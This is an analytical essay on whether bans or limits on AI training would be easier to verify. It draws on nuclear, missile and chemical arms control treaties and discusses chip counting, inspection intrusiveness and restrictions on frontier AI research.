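Nobody has yet verified a ban or a limit on AI training, but governments have tried both on weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974, 22 years before countries began signing a ban on all nuclear tests. The two countries also destroyed one class of missile and set ceilings on others. Evidence from these treaties can be used to test the common claim that a ban is easier to verify than a limit because, under a ban, anything forbidden that inspectors find is a breach.

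Weapons treaties are an imperfect guide to AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) predicts that inspectors in both fields will face well-resourced cheaters and have to check countrywide stocks of equipment with civilian uses. But it expects governments to accept less costly verification for AI, at least while they treat AI as a low security priority. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control relies on physical measurements that outside experts can confirm, and that no comparable method can detect a harmful outcome from an AI system in advance. This is a serious problem for any treaty banning "dangerous" models, but less so for rules about chips and training compute, which inspectors can at least try to count.

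### The 1946 case for an international monopoly

The fullest argument that a ban is easier to verify dates from March 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. A government committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, had asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, led the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They had started out looking for a workable inspection system but concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail.

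Their first premise was that making fuel for power stations and making explosives for bombs are largely the same process. If countries ran their own atomic programs and merely promised not to build bombs, inspectors would have to work out what each operator intended to do with material it could lawfully produce.

No single checkpoint would be reliable, so inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for one uranium enrichment plant. These inspectors would have to question people of any rank and track where scientists, and probably students, worked.

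The consultants also doubted that an agency that only carried out inspections could stay competent. Talented engineers would not want to spend their careers looking for bad faith, and inspectors who did no research would soon know less than the people they inspected. They might fail to recognize a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

Rivalry would make all of this worse. As long as countries competed in work that could lead to a bomb, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret program.

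The case for a monopoly then rested on the fact that only uranium can start a chain reaction and that rich deposits of it form only under special geological conditions. An international agency could therefore own the world's uranium mines, enrichment plants and large reactors. Countries could keep work that posed little danger, such as medical research and running small reactors on "denatured" fuel that the agency had treated to make it unsuitable for bombs.

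Under this plan, a national uranium mine would be illegal whatever the ore was meant for. Barnard and colleagues called the opening of such a mine a "red light", because other countries could respond without waiting to see how the country used the ore. They argued that it is far easier to discover an operation that should not exist than misuse inside a lawful one.

That argument combines two claims, that a monopoly makes a violation easier to recognize and that it makes one easier to find. The first is certainly true, because the rule removes any innocent explanation. The second does not follow from the first, and the consultants admitted that camouflage or a remote location could make a violation much harder to find. They were confident only because a bomb program needed so many large and unusual facilities that nobody could hide all of them.

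### Objections to the plan

Several members of Acheson's committee were not convinced. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), the chemist James Conant and General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the consultants had understated the need for inspection. Conant considered it vital that inspectors could go where they needed to.

Other critics doubted that an agency could control every source of uranium. One was a mining engineer on the staff of Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman had chosen to present the American plan to the United Nations. Another adviser pointed out that some countries produced uranium as a by-product of mining that was important to their economies, and would not hand those mines over. Baruch replaced ownership of the mines with a vaguer "dominion" over the ore. He also warned that people had placed too much hope in denaturing.

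The Soviet Union rejected the monopoly. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said that the proposed inspections would violate national sovereignty. The Soviet counterproposal offered periodic inspections of declared plants but barely addressed hidden ones. The talks ended in November 1949, two months after the world learned of the first Soviet atomic explosion.

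No country therefore ever tested the red light. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which reviews the period for lessons, finds that even radical schemes for international control can win broad support, so the plan was less fanciful than its failure suggests. But two of the plan's technical assumptions later looked weak. Wu notes that prospectors found uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946, and that after 25 years nobody had shown that denaturing worked in practice.

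For AI, advanced chips could play the role of uranium. They may even be easier to control at the source, since they come from a handful of manufacturers rather than from mines. But uranium had few commercial uses in 1946, whereas companies already run ordinary services on millions of AI chips. A national stock of chips would be a warning sign only under a ban that removed them. If the ban allowed inference, inspectors would still have to check how each country used its chips, which is the kind of task the consultants thought would fail. The need for uranium was also fixed by physics, while the number of chips needed for a forbidden model falls every year.

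The consultants wanted the agency's inspectors to work alongside its researchers so that they would recognize new methods. This reasoning applies well to an international AI lab, because staff who had trained frontier models would be better at spotting an unusual training run than auditors who had only read about training them.

The consultants also worried that a country might seize the agency's plants on its territory. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries so that none would gain a military advantage, a principle that the United Nations negotiators later adopted. An AI lab at a single site, as in one version of MAGIC, would leave its host with the entire lab if the agreement collapsed. Other countries would also have less time to respond. The consultants estimated that a country would need two or three years to make a few weapons from fuel diverted from one of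 the safer power reactors, but a country that seized a data center with 100,000 H100s could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about a month.

### Measuring nuclear tests or only detecting them

Nuclear testing is the most direct comparison, because negotiators wrote both a limit and a ban for the same activity. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited underground tests with yields above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A member of the Soviet delegation recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the negotiators left the figure to the American and Soviet leaders, expecting a limit between 100 and 300 kilotons.

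Each country estimated the other's yields from seismic waves. The relationship is roughly:

m = a + b × log₁₀(Y)

Here m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and b is about 0.8. The value of a depends on the rock at the test site and along the path of the waves. American scientists knew this value well for their own site in Nevada, but rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbed less of the energy, so an explosion of the same size produced a stronger signal. If analysts set a too low by only 0.24, they would estimate twice the true yield and mistake a lawful 150-kiloton test for a 300-kiloton one.

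This led to years of accusations. In 1977 the Carter administration began correcting for the difference in rock. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) described the correction as a way to avoid confronting Moscow, since it made tests that had appeared to be around 300 kilotons count as lawful. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, replied that the accusers had not properly accounted for geology. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported that statistical studies of Soviet tests showed a pattern consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

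The critics had a legitimate complaint about accuracy, even if they were wrong about cheating. *Test ban compliance* describes the view that distant seismic stations could not measure yields accurately enough, and the method its supporters preferred, which was to bury a cable near the explosion and measure how fast the shock wave crushed it. That speed shows the yield, regardless of how the rock affects waves farther away.

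In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear explosions on site. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the success of these experiments led to the ratification of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in December 1990, 16 years after it was signed. The final rules allowed on-site measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons.

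The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, prohibits every nuclear explosion. This removes the dispute over yields, because any confirmed explosion is a breach, whatever its size. In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment had asked separately how small an explosion seismologists could monitor with high confidence and how accurately they could measure an explosion's yield. Inspectors need to be able to monitor very small explosions to verify a total ban, whereas they need accurate yield measurements to verify a limit of 150 kilotons.

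To enforce the ban, seismologists have to distinguish small explosions from earthquakes. *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* explains that an explosion pushes outward equally in all directions, so it produces mainly compression waves. An earthquake also produces strong sideways waves, because two blocks of rock slide past each other. The article, written before the treaty existed, expresses confidence that seismology was good enough to monitor a ban.

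That confidence has held up for explosions of any military size. The treaty is not in force because the United States, China and several other countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. But its network of more than 300 monitoring stations already works and detected all six of North Korea's announced tests, including the first, which probably had a yield below one kiloton.

Smaller explosions are much harder to monitor. A country that tests in a large underground cavity can, in theory, weaken the seismic signal about 70-fold, so that a five-kiloton explosion looks like one of 70 tons, the size of an ordinary mining blast. The treaty also permits experiments in which nuclear material never sustains a chain reaction, and nobody can distinguish these from a distance from a forbidden explosion with the force of a few kilograms of TNT. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence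 Agency said that Russia was probably not complying with the zero-yield standard. Russia denied it, and seismic records could not confirm or refute the claim.

The ban on nuclear tests was easier to check than the limit when tests were large, but harder when they were very small. Under the 150-kiloton limit, any test near the threshold was obvious worldwide, so the only dispute was about its size. A cap on AI training near the frontier would lead to similar disputes about size, because nobody would doubt that a national lab was training. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP is more like the ban on very small nuclear tests, since a violation may be too small to notice.

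Governments could copy the 1988 experiments by running an agreed training job in each other's data centers, with a known model and known data, and comparing the meters' readings with the true amount of computation. This would help correct a systematic error before it led to a false accusation. They could not copy the worldwide seismic network, because the traffic of a training run stays inside the building, while seismic waves from a test cross borders without anyone's permission.

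### Destroying missiles and counting them

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned an entire class of weapon, ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Article I required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles and never have such systems again (Reagan Library, 1987). By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

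Inspectors began by checking each side's declared inventory at 130 Soviet and 31 American sites. They then watched crews destroy the missiles and confirmed that the bases had closed. The Federation of American Scientists counts 452 such inspections by the American agency alone, including short-notice visits. The work shrank as the missiles were destroyed. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15, then 10, and none after 13 years.

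A limit requires inspectors for as long as it lasts. START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, allowed each side 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers carrying no more than 6,000 warheads. It used inspections similar to those of the INF Treaty. But because START allowed some missiles, finding one was not evidence of a breach, and inspectors had to know how many existed and how many warheads each one carried.

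Satellite images show missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carries. START's negotiators solved most of this problem with counting rules, which assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. Inspectors could open a few missiles a year to check that none carried more. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as a single warhead, although it could carry many bombs. The official total therefore differed from the true number of warheads, but both sides could check it.

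A compute treaty could use the same method and count each data center as doing all the training its chips are capable of, whatever they actually do. A site with 10,000 H100s would count as doing about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP of training a year even if it only served users. Inspectors would then have to count chips but not distinguish training from inference. But governments would have to set very generous national allowances or lose many ordinary AI services, and a generous allowance would leave room for a very large training run.

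Limits on warheads are also safer than limits on models, because a small violation matters less. If a country hid one missile with ten warheads, it would exceed START's ceiling by less than 0.2 percent, which would hardly change the military balance. A single forbidden model could matter far more, because its owner can copy the weights onto every chip it has.

### Why inspectors stayed at Votkinsk

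The INF Treaty is the best evidence that a ban can be simple to verify, yet it needed permanent inspectors at one factory. The Votkinsk plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and went on producing the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had similar-looking first stages, their canisters were about the same size and weight, and they left the factory in similar railcars. The clearest external difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 meters on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters on the SS-25.

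According to *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, the American negotiators therefore pressed for permanent monitoring. Up to 30 inspectors watched the gate and the perimeter around the clock, without entering the plant. They could weigh and measure any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile, and use an imaging system to check the dimensions of the missile inside. Eight times a year, they could choose a missile and have its canister opened.

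Opening canisters alone would have been a weak check. If the plant had shipped 80 missiles in a year and one had been an SS-20, opening eight canisters at random would have had a 10 percent chance of finding it. With eight SS-20s among the 80, the chance of finding at least one would have been about 59 percent. But the Soviet Union could not know which canisters the inspectors would choose, and the imaging system covered the canisters they did not open.

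Even this arrangement caused trouble in March 1990, when a railcar carrying a missile left the plant during a disagreement over the imaging system. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) calls the episode a rare low point for the treaty. The two governments resolved it within weeks. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they agreed on changes that met Soviet concerns without reducing what the system could do under the treaty.

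The treaty also allowed each country only one type of look-alike, a permitted missile with a stage that resembled a banned one, provided that the country produced no other such stage (treaty text printed in Los Angeles Times, 1987). If, after the treaty's first two years, the Soviet Union went a year without assembling look-alikes, monitoring would end at both Votkinsk and the American plant that Soviet inspectors watched in return. The negotiators evidently wanted inspectors at the plants because of the permitted missile.

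A different look-alike contributed to the treaty's collapse. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017) reports analysts' speculation that the missile resembled the Kalibr, a Russian ship-launched cruise missile. The INF Treaty did not restrict sea-launched missiles, so the same basic design could be legal at sea and illegal on land. Inspections had ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew in 2019 with the dispute unresolved.

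Gate monitoring would suit AI chip packaging plants, where inspectors could count finished chips without learning how the plants make them. It would work less well at data centers because the same chip can do inference or training, whereas an SS-25 remained an SS-25 after it left Votkinsk. The fast links between racks would be the closest equivalent to the 20-centimeter difference. A treaty could also copy the rule on look-alikes by permitting only a few standard designs for inference data centers.

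### A chemical ban beside a chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, resembles a ban on frontier training that leaves national AI services running. It prohibits chemical weapons but allows a large chemical industry to keep operating, including plants that handle the ingredients of weapons. Whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon depends on its intended use and on whether its type and quantity fit a permitted purpose. Inspectors therefore have to consider intent, as they would have under the arrangement that Lilienthal's group rejected. To make this manageable, the convention grades chemicals by their danger and commercial uses.

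| Group | Example | Lawful uses | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Very few | No more than one tonne per country, for purposes such as medical research and protection |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, from which mustard gas can be made in one step | Inks and dyes | Plants generally declare amounts above one tonne a year |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War | Plastics | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year |
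| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of ordinary products | All of industry | Plants generally declare total production above 200 tonnes a year |

So the ban includes a cap on the most dangerous chemicals and a duty to report most of the others. Inspectors visit a sample of the declared plants each year.

The convention worked better for declared weapons than for undeclared ones. Inspectors verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators from the treaty organization later found reasonable grounds to believe that its air force had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. Chlorine is not on any of the convention's schedules because cities use it to purify drinking water.

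Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but none ever has. Accusing another member is politically risky, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. A right to demand such inspections in an AI treaty might go unused for the same reasons.

The convention's graded rules would suit AI data centers. The strictest checks could apply to large clusters with fast internal links, and small or poorly connected ones might only need a declaration. Chemical inspectors, however, can test a pipe or the soil for the characteristic substances that nerve agents break down into, which may reveal production long after it has stopped. A chip keeps no such trace of its past work once its operator has cleared the memory. Converting a chemical plant also takes time and may leave visible changes, whereas a data center can switch to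 training within hours.

### When a ban was easier to check

Bans were easier to check than limits when the forbidden object had no lawful look-alike and a violation had to be large enough to find. The bases and missiles that the INF Treaty eliminated met both conditions. But the ban saved little effort at the Votkinsk factory, which made the SS-25, a lawful missile that resembled a banned one. American inspectors were stationed at the factory gate to verify the INF ban. They stayed until 2009, long after their INF rights had ended, because START limited the SS-25 and gave them the right to count the missiles coming out.

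For AI, a ban that shuts down or removes national chips meets the first condition at declared sites, but a ban that allows inference does not. A ban that allows inference and sets its threshold as low as 10^24 FLOP fails both conditions, and the historical argument for a total ban no longer applies to it.

States may also have had less incentive to cheat on the successful bans than they would on an AI ban. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. When the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their ground-launched missiles, both kept sea- and air-launched ones. A state that gave up frontier training would have no comparable substitute of its own and would have to rely on access to the international lab's models.

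## What inspectors must be allowed to see

An inspection disadvantages even a state that has obeyed the treaty, because inspectors looking for a breach also see other things. A regime can be intrusive because inspectors have to examine many places and people, or because they have to learn a lot at each one. The common view that a ban must be more intrusive than a cap is based on the first kind of intrusion, since inspectors have to confirm that something is absent everywhere.

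The compute threshold largely determines how many places inspectors need access to. For a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP, they could concentrate on roughly a thousand large data centers, but for a run of 10^24 FLOP they would also have to consider many thousands of smaller ones and ordinary buildings.

The information inspectors need at each site depends on what its operator may lawfully do there. If the operator may not have AI chips, inspectors only need to look for chips. If it may train models up to a limit, they need to know how large each training run was and which earlier models it built on.

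| Rule | Places to examine | What inspectors must learn there |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, national AI chips removed | Former data centers, chip factories, any building that could hide a forbidden cluster | Whether AI chips are present |
| Ban, national inference allowed | The same, plus every working data center | Whether any job is training, and which weights are running |
| Cap near the frontier | Data centers large enough for a run above the cap, and suspected hidden sites | The size of each run and its links to earlier runs |
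| Reporting duty | Data centers large enough for a run above the reporting size, and suspected hidden sites | Whether each declaration is true |

A ban that removes the chips can require inspecting far more buildings than a cap near the frontier, but inspectors learn much less in each. An empty server hall reveals nothing about a company's algorithms, whereas enforcing a cap means examining records of the company's most valuable work. At declared sites, this ban is therefore less intrusive than a cap, contrary to the common view. The common view is right about a ban that allows inference and has a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, because inspectors would have to visit many buildings and would learn a lot in each.

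To confirm that a declaration made under a reporting duty is true, inspectors need nearly the same records as they would under a cap. A reporting duty seems the least intrusive of the four rules only if inspectors take the declarations on trust.

### Why states refuse inspections

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the information inspectors pick up is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. In their model, one state promises not to arm and another monitors it. Inspections have to be revealing enough to deter cheating. If both states value the future almost as much as the present, the condition is roughly:

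τ ≥ (λ × (G − S) − k) / ((1 − λ) × S)

In a given period, τ is the chance that inspectors detect cheating, and λ is the chance that the cheating succeeds. G is what a successful cheater gains compared with being punished, S is what the two states together gain from the deal, and k is the cost of cheating. The table below uses invented values of S = 10 and k = 0.5.

| Chance that cheating succeeds in a period | Detection needed if success is worth 20 | Detection needed if success is worth 50 |
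|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 39% |
| 20% | 19% | 94% |

A ban can require closer monitoring than a cap because a successful violation is worth more under a ban. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a state with advanced nuclear technology, for which a limit of zero weapons needs more monitoring than a limit of a hundred.

Inspections also have an upper limit. If they reveal too many weaknesses, the monitoring state gains more by exploiting them than by keeping the deal, so the other state refuses to let inspectors in. A deal is possible only if the least monitoring that deters cheating is still safe for the inspected state.

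Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that had hidden the programs. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A government that kept inspectors out of a military data center could be misunderstood in the same way, even if it was only protecting lawful secrets.

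States may also want to hide weakness. Between the world wars, British officials opposed inspections partly because France would have learned how few military supplies Britain had. A country with too few working AI chips might likewise not want its rivals to count them.

Coe and Vaynman also examine the Cold War. The arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. The documents they cite show that officials worried about the trade-off, but are weaker evidence that it was decisive, because the same governments also distrusted each other for other reasons.

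The severity of the trade-off depends on what other secrets a site holds. A state risks less by opening civilian companies' sites to inspectors than by opening military ones. AI data centers often have both civilian and military uses. For example, a company may run a chatbot and an intelligence agency's software in the same building.

### What a duty to report would reveal

In *Proving the Negative*, an article in the national security publication War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) applies the argument to AI. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set size. These runs would be lawful if declared and monitored. Data center operators would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run office would compare them with lists of chips and ask for access to a site when something looked wrong.

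Daley describes this as a deliberately demanding example, although he considers an exchange of warnings a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities. Each country would get warning of the other's progress, and neither would have to stop. He thinks such an exchange is most plausible if neither side expects a small lead to last. A country that expected a lead in AI to be decisive would have little reason to warn the other of it.

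Even under this agreement, inspectors who check the number of chips, their network connections and their use could learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power for one project, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for national security work. A series of reports could show how often a lab runs experiments, even if each one contained very little. The inspected country would also have to consider what others might later learn from the stored data with better AI systems.

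Daley expects these problems to reinforce one another. A country that fears spying provides less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests.

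Daley proposes a standard he calls "filterability". Equipment and procedures would separate evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than relying only on inspectors' promises to ignore what they didn't need to know. The inspected country could also check what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. Daley cites a method that measured and reduced leakage of unrelated information in six limited verification tasks, but considers it unproven that a whole regime could meet this standard against a hostile state.

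### Limiting what inspectors see

Arms control treaties already limit what inspectors can see through a procedure called managed access. The inspected state must let inspectors in but may hide things unrelated to the treaty. During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether listed substances are present. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors' concerns in other ways. IAEA inspectors work under similar rules at some nuclear sites.

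The INF missile treaty depended on a compromise of this kind. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and anywhere, then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its own most sensitive factories. For the Soviet missile plant, American negotiators devised a sensor that would identify a banned missile without revealing technical details of permitted ones. They accepted that the Soviet Union could hide some violations.

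In a data center, the evidence is inside the computers, so a state that logged them off would hide what the inspectors came to check. Managed access therefore has to protect data as well as rooms, for example by using hashed traffic records and replay in a closed facility.

Limiting what inspectors can see protects a site's secrets best under a ban that removes the chips, because inspectors would not have to read any data. A military base could cover its radars and lock its files while inspectors looked for AI racks and the power and cooling they need.

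Under a ban that allows inference, limiting network links and wiping memory would keep users' requests private, because neither requires inspectors to read the requests. The weights could stay secret if a closed facility compared their hashes with the approved list. Inspectors would still learn how many chips a site has and how busy they are, which is sensitive information for an army that runs its own models there.

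Under a cap, the closed facility could keep a lab's code and training data from inspectors and report only whether a run was within the limit. It would be harder to hide how many large runs the lab makes, when they begin and which models they build on, because inspectors need those facts to calculate the totals. Under a reporting duty, the lab declares the existence and size of its runs, so managed access protects only the underlying details.

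Another option is a neutral inspectorate that tells the parties only whether a state has complied. Coe and Vaynman note that this works only if both sides trust the inspectorate. The international lab's own researchers would be well qualified to inspect, but under coexistence they would compete with the labs they inspected. Under a monopoly that conflict would mostly disappear, because there would be no lawful national frontier programs with secrets to protect.

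### Inspectors inside the labs

Managed access for data depends on equipment that engineers are still developing. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that governments need not wait for it. The paper, by two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, proposes Whole-Lab Inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would each work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could enter offices and data centers, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything.

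Most of the necessary records already exist, because companies log their experiments and, according to Choussat and Khoja, usually record employees' screens and keystrokes too. Inspectors could use AI systems to search this material and then examine anything suspicious themselves.

The proposal would enforce limits on AI development rather than ban it completely. Inspectors could review the jobs that use the most compute and check whether AI systems were doing AI research on their own. They could limit how long such systems work unsupervised and stop them from starting training runs. They could also restrict post-training to permitted subjects, such as medicine or safety, and measure how much each round improved a model. A FLOP cap could not distinguish between these kinds of work.

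Whole-Lab Inspection therefore covers few places but examines them in more depth than any of the four rules requires. The strongest objection to it is that each country would give its main rival a complete view of its leading companies. Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets leak anyway, because employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs in company chat groups, and a determined state can bribe staff or break into networks.

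That reply is only partly convincing. An inspector with full reading rights could get nearly all of a lab's secrets every day, whereas a spy gets only some of them, often late. The leading country would also lose more than the follower. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, agrees that corporate security would probably not stop a well-resourced state, but expects that labs could delay secret projects by protecting their methods. A lab's files may also include customers' data, work for armed forces and details of how the lab protects its model weights.

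Choussat and Khoja compare their inspectors with the Americans and Russians who counted warheads in each other's bases. The warhead inspectors had much narrower access. They could count warheads without reading weapon designs or officers' messages. The INF negotiations succeeded only after the United States gave up its demand for nearly unlimited access.

Inspectors would also depend on records that the company produces. A company acting alone would find it hard to falsify the messages, code and chip logs of thousands of employees consistently, so the method should work well in that case. But a government that controlled the company could move the forbidden work to another building. For that case Choussat and Khoja rely on chipmakers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data, and are confident that these would reveal any large hidden project. That confidence is hard to share,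 because researchers have not traced millions of chips to an owner and smugglers have probably taken hundreds of thousands into China.

### Publishing the research

The AI Futures Project recommends going further than letting a rival's inspectors read a lab's research. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists forcing more transparency from AI labs among the main aims of Plan A. Plan A's team prefers a version called total research transparency, in which almost all frontier research would be public at once, including algorithms, code and experiment records. Model weights, much of the training data and some other sensitive information would stay inside the data centers.

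Outgoing data would be limited to about 1 megabyte per second, and everyone could read whatever left the site. At that rate, sending out a trillion-byte model would take about 12 days.

Publishing algorithms largely removes the trade-off for them, since inspectors cannot steal algorithms that are already public. It would also let outside researchers look for violations, and companies would have less reason to race for new methods that their competitors would see immediately. But secret projects would get the same methods. The team very roughly guesses that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under this arrangement, compared with 47 percent if auditors published only edited reports and 14 percent if researchers had to stay inside a sealed site. The team accepts the higher figure because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects, and it tries to limit the damage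 by slowing the discovery of new algorithms.

Critics reply that the plan would destroy some of the world's most valuable trade secrets and require the United States to give up much of its lead. Publication also can't be undone, and companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them. The team expects opposition from leading companies and much of the US executive branch. It says Plan A could work with less openness, as long as American and Chinese auditors could still see how the other country's chips were used.

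### Restricting research itself

A halt like the one in MIRI's draft treaty would instead forbid much of this research. AI progress depends on compute, data and algorithms. Scher, who works at MIRI, argues that if a treaty restricts only compute, better data and algorithms will continue to make AI more capable. A lasting halt would therefore also have to restrict research that advances general AI capabilities, and possibly the design of better AI chips. It might also have to cover methods that would defeat inspections, such as training across many small sites. Scher leaves the exact list open and asks how anyone could verify such restrictions.

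Small experiments are the hardest to detect. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half of the innovations took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP, to develop. That work would fall below both of the limits at which monitoring starts in MIRI's draft, 16 H100s and 10^22 FLOP. Testing an idea at large scale takes far more compute and is easier to notice.

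Inspectors would have to watch people as well as chips. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of relevant researchers, but it could be anywhere from thousands to tens of millions, depending on who counts as relevant. He lists 28 verification methods, a few of which prevent violations rather than detect them.

| Target | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations | Research needs few chips and leaves few physical traces |
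| Declared labs and researchers | AI review of code, resident auditors, monitored work devices, advance review of plans and papers | Confirming that the review covers all the work |
| Declared chips | Review of training methods and data, monitoring of inference, lists of approved models | No view of undeclared chips |
| Spread of models and methods | Security for weights and algorithms, limits on models that could do AI research | Ideas are small and easy to carry |

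Some of these methods have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Others would be new to computer science, such as making researchers work in secure rooms without their phones or submit papers to inspectors before publication.

One of the more promising methods is for inspectors to review training code on monitored chips for unfamiliar algorithms. A secret group might develop a better algorithm on a small hidden cluster and then want to use it in a large monitored data center. Inspectors who reviewed the code there could notice an unpublished method. The group could still use the algorithm on its hidden chips.

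Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective methods for secret projects. For declared labs, he favors automated review of code and inference, which could pass only suspicious cases to a human. He guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. He is uncertain how well states could verify the restrictions.

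He also expects the task to change as AI systems take over research. A secret project now needs both experts and chips. Once AI systems can do the research, it will need only chips and a copy of a capable model, so interviews and whistleblowers will become less useful. But monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

Research is harder to inspect than data centers, and a comparison from Coe and Vaynman helps explain why. To verify a ban on producing nuclear material, inspectors visit a few large plants. To verify a ban on turning that material into weapons, they might have to enter many military bases to look for small, quick work that resembles testing ordinary explosives. Verifying a chip ban is more like inspecting the plants, at least for large clusters, while verifying a research ban is more like searching the bases.

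### Whether a monopoly needs the same restrictions

Under a monopoly, frontier research continues inside the international lab. Restrictions on outside researchers would still slow the decline in how much compute a dangerous model needs, but the lab would probably become the most important source of new methods. Its staff would come from the member states, and many would eventually go home, where they could still remember the lab's algorithms even if they hadn't been allowed to take any files.

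Member states might try to prevent this by keeping researchers inside the lab, as in the strictest of Plan A's arrangements. Few scientists would accept that for long, and the governments that paid for the lab would presumably want some of its findings. If researchers can leave, the lab is closer to the arrangement in which the AI Futures Project guesses 47 percent of algorithmic progress leaks.

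Inspectors could concentrate on former staff. If the lab had 2,000 researchers and a tenth left each year, inspectors would have 200 new people a year to interview about their later work, which is far easier than monitoring tens of thousands of researchers around the world. Scientists could accept these conditions when they joined the lab. The interviews would not stop a government from learning the methods, but they would make it harder for that government to employ the same people in a secret program without inspectors noticing.

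How much further the restrictions must go depends on the ban line and the lab's lead. If the line is 10^24 FLOP and the lab has paused, outside discoveries could soon make permitted models dangerous, so a monopoly would need nearly the same restrictions as a general halt. If the lab keeps a large lead and the parties mainly fear being overtaken, they could tolerate ordinary university research. If they instead fear that any group could lose control of a dangerous system, the lab's lead does not help, and they would need to restrict outside research even while the lab advances.

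### How many people the rules would touch

Astral Codex Ten says Plan A's chip controls would apply to chip factories, the companies that buy AI chips and the data centers that house them, in response to critics who have called the controls a global surveillance state. These businesses would have to register and accept inspections, much like the factories and pharmacies that handle addictive medicines in the United States. An H100 costs about $40,000, so hardly anyone has one at home. The article also notes that the US government adopted several controls of its own in January 2026, including identity checks on chipmakers' customers, without much public protest.

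A contributor to Plan A concedes that it would have some costs. He guesses that the chip industry's regulatory burden would rise from average to heavier than that of about 95 percent of American industries. Companies could no longer train new models for open release after 2030. If production of phones and computers roughly doubled, governments might have to tax them or require redesigned chips that cannot train AI.

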